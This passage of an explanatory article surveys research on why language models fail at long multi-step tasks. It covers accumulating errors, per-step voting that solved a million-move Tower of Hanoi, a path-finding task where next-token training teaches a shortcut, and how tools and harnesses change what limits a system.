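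1 − exp(−1 ÷ (*r* × *c*²))

Suppose a model is right half the time on tasks of 100 moves. This formula gives an accuracy of 94% for 50 moves and 16% for 200. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall much more gradually, from 71% to 25%.

The Tower of Hanoi test of the formula always used ten disks and varied how many moves the models had to give. The disks' labels were shuffled so that memorized solutions wouldn't help, and the models were given a rule that determines each move. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed on longer answers, and the formula fitted the decline. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines, so this is weak evidence about attention. Changing the prompt gave better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro at multiplication when Flash was told to label every digit with its place, which should make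 the right digit easier to find, and Pro was given an ordinary prompt.

### Carrying out a plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would reach 69 turns before its chance fell that low.

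Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier totals in the conversation with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so their main problem was their own earlier mistakes rather than the length of the text. Larger models were no less affected by these mistakes.

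The training task could well explain this, since a page with several wrong sums is more likely than an average page to contain another. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have the problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their developers had used reinforcement learning to train them to answer correctly, which may have weakened their tendency to match the preceding text. But these models also didn't see their earlier reasoning, so the change in training may not be the whole explanation.

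Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add up at least 80% of the time. Without written working, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six words. Reasoning models did much better:

| Model | Words added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

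If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. A difference of 0.04 percentage points in the error rate per step was therefore enough for a fivefold difference in length.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a network could do the additions in parallel, so a failure at seven words may not be due to a shortage of layers. They describe their results as observations about current models, not as inherent properties of transformers.

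### One move at a time

If accumulating errors cause the collapse, checking each move should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning stage, solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. They made a new call to the model for each move and gave it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

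If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

*p*ᵏ ÷ (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

For *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is then 99.9%. Without voting, it would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

Splitting a task into single moves isn't enough by itself. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models playing the Tower of Hanoi step by step kept looping back to earlier positions.

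Voting also fails where a model is usually wrong. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move to 23%. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checker Jumping. o4-mini's error rate was low at every step of the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, it was close to zero at most steps but above 50% at a few once there were 12 or more checkers on each side. GPT-5.2 had such steps with 15 checkers on each side.

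They dealt with this by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that it could notice when a move led to trouble, and by combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers a side in 76% of runs. GPT-5.2, using little reasoning, solved it with 17 a side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models of early 2025 had collapsed at around four a side, which takes 24 moves.

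Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with mostly different steps. A limit of the transformer design should have affected them all at similar steps, so these difficulties probably come from what each model happened to learn.

### A path that is easy to find backwards

Accumulated errors can't explain a model that goes wrong at the very first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a small path-finding task in which this happens. Several arms lead out from one starting point, for example:

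```
29 → 12 → 6  → 59 → 2
29 → 17 → 38 → 58 → 34
29 → 25 → 26 → 47 → 9
```

The network receives the links as a shuffled list of pairs, such as "6 59" and "29 17", together with the start, 29, and a goal, say 2. It has to write the path from start to goal. Only the first step, to 12, is difficult, because each later number follows from a single pair. Working backwards from the goal is easy, since only 59 leads to 2, only 6 leads to 59, and so on.

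Transformers and the state-space model Mamba, trained on 200,000 such graphs, learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, both did no better than picking an arm at random.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame what the network sees during training. When it has to predict 59, it has already received the correct path as far as 6, so it only needs to find the pair that starts with 6. It quickly learns this shortcut, which works for every number except 12. To predict 12, it has to work back from 2 through 59 and 6, and training no longer rewards it for getting part of this right. To confirm that the networks were using the shortcut, the researchers gave them a wrong first step, and the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end.

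The failure of two architectures suggests a shared cause, but doesn't prove that the cause is the training, because Transformers and Mamba also share a weakness at tracking permutations. Two further experiments give stronger evidence that it is. In one, the networks learned to write the path backwards, which shows that they could follow the links, although writing backwards removes the need to plan. In the other, the researchers kept the original order but hid the correct path during training, so the network had to predict all of the path's numbers from the graph alone and couldn't use the shortcut. In most cases the networks then couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs they solved new problems too. Those successes show that the architecture wasn't what had prevented them from finding the path.

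Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that next-token prediction itself caused the failure, and conjectured that it would cause similar failures in harder tasks, such as planning a story. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) refuted the stronger part of this by getting transformers to learn the task with ordinary next-token training. One successful change was to hide or replace only some of the path during training. If 12 is hidden, the network has to predict 6 by working back from 2 through 59. This is a shorter version of the problem of predicting 12, so the network can learn the method one step at a time.

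Another change was to list each arm's pairs in order, though still mixed in with pairs from other arms. This helped even though the shortcut was still available. The causal mask lets a network pass information only from earlier pairs to later ones, so when the order is random, the network has to learn different ways of following the same link. The mask therefore made the task harder but not impossible.

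These remedies worked less well on larger graphs. Frydenlund had already proved that a transformer needs only about as many layers as the logarithm of the path's length, so suitable weights exist for quite long paths, but practical training methods may not find them. If a network has enough layers for a task but fails because nobody knows how to train it, the failure isn't an architectural limit by the definition used here, though a user might not notice the difference.

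### Where the system ends

GPT-4.1-mini chose every move in the 20-disk solution, but an ordinary program divided up the task, counted the votes and discarded suspicious answers. Whether the model solved the puzzle depends on whether that program counts as part of the system. The same model has different limits depending on what we include:

| System | What limits it |
|---|---|
| One forward pass | The number of layers |
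| The model with written working | Its error rate and the length of text it can handle |
| The model called repeatedly by a program | Steps at which it is usually wrong |
| The model writing and running code | Whether it can write the right program, and the computer's time and memory |

Writing out intermediate steps helps a network get around the limit on what it can compute in a single pass, but doesn't remove that limit, just as a person who solves the puzzle DONALD + GERALD on paper still has a small short-term memory.

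Tools can also overcome failures unrelated to layers. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models work out a hidden formula one term at a time. At each stage, the model received all of the earlier terms and some new examples. It had to calculate what the earlier terms contributed to each example, cancel that out, and identify the next term from what was left. The prompt contained all the information the model needed, but the amount of calculation grew with every term. Without tools, the models' accuracy collapsed as the number of terms rose, sooner in small models than in leading ones. Koplow and colleagues did not see this collapse when the models could write and run code.

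Both sides of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* made a defensible choice about what to count as part of the system being tested. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know what models could work out by themselves, so they excluded code. Lawsen wanted to know whether the models understood the puzzle, and a correct program is good evidence of that. They disagreed partly because each side treated a result about one system, either the model alone or the model with code, as a result about the other.

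The right boundary depends on the question. To learn whether a model could carry out a long plan without leaving any readable trace, researchers should test single passes, where the number of layers matters most. A company deciding whether to give an AI agent a job with thousands of steps should test the agent with the tools and checks it will have.
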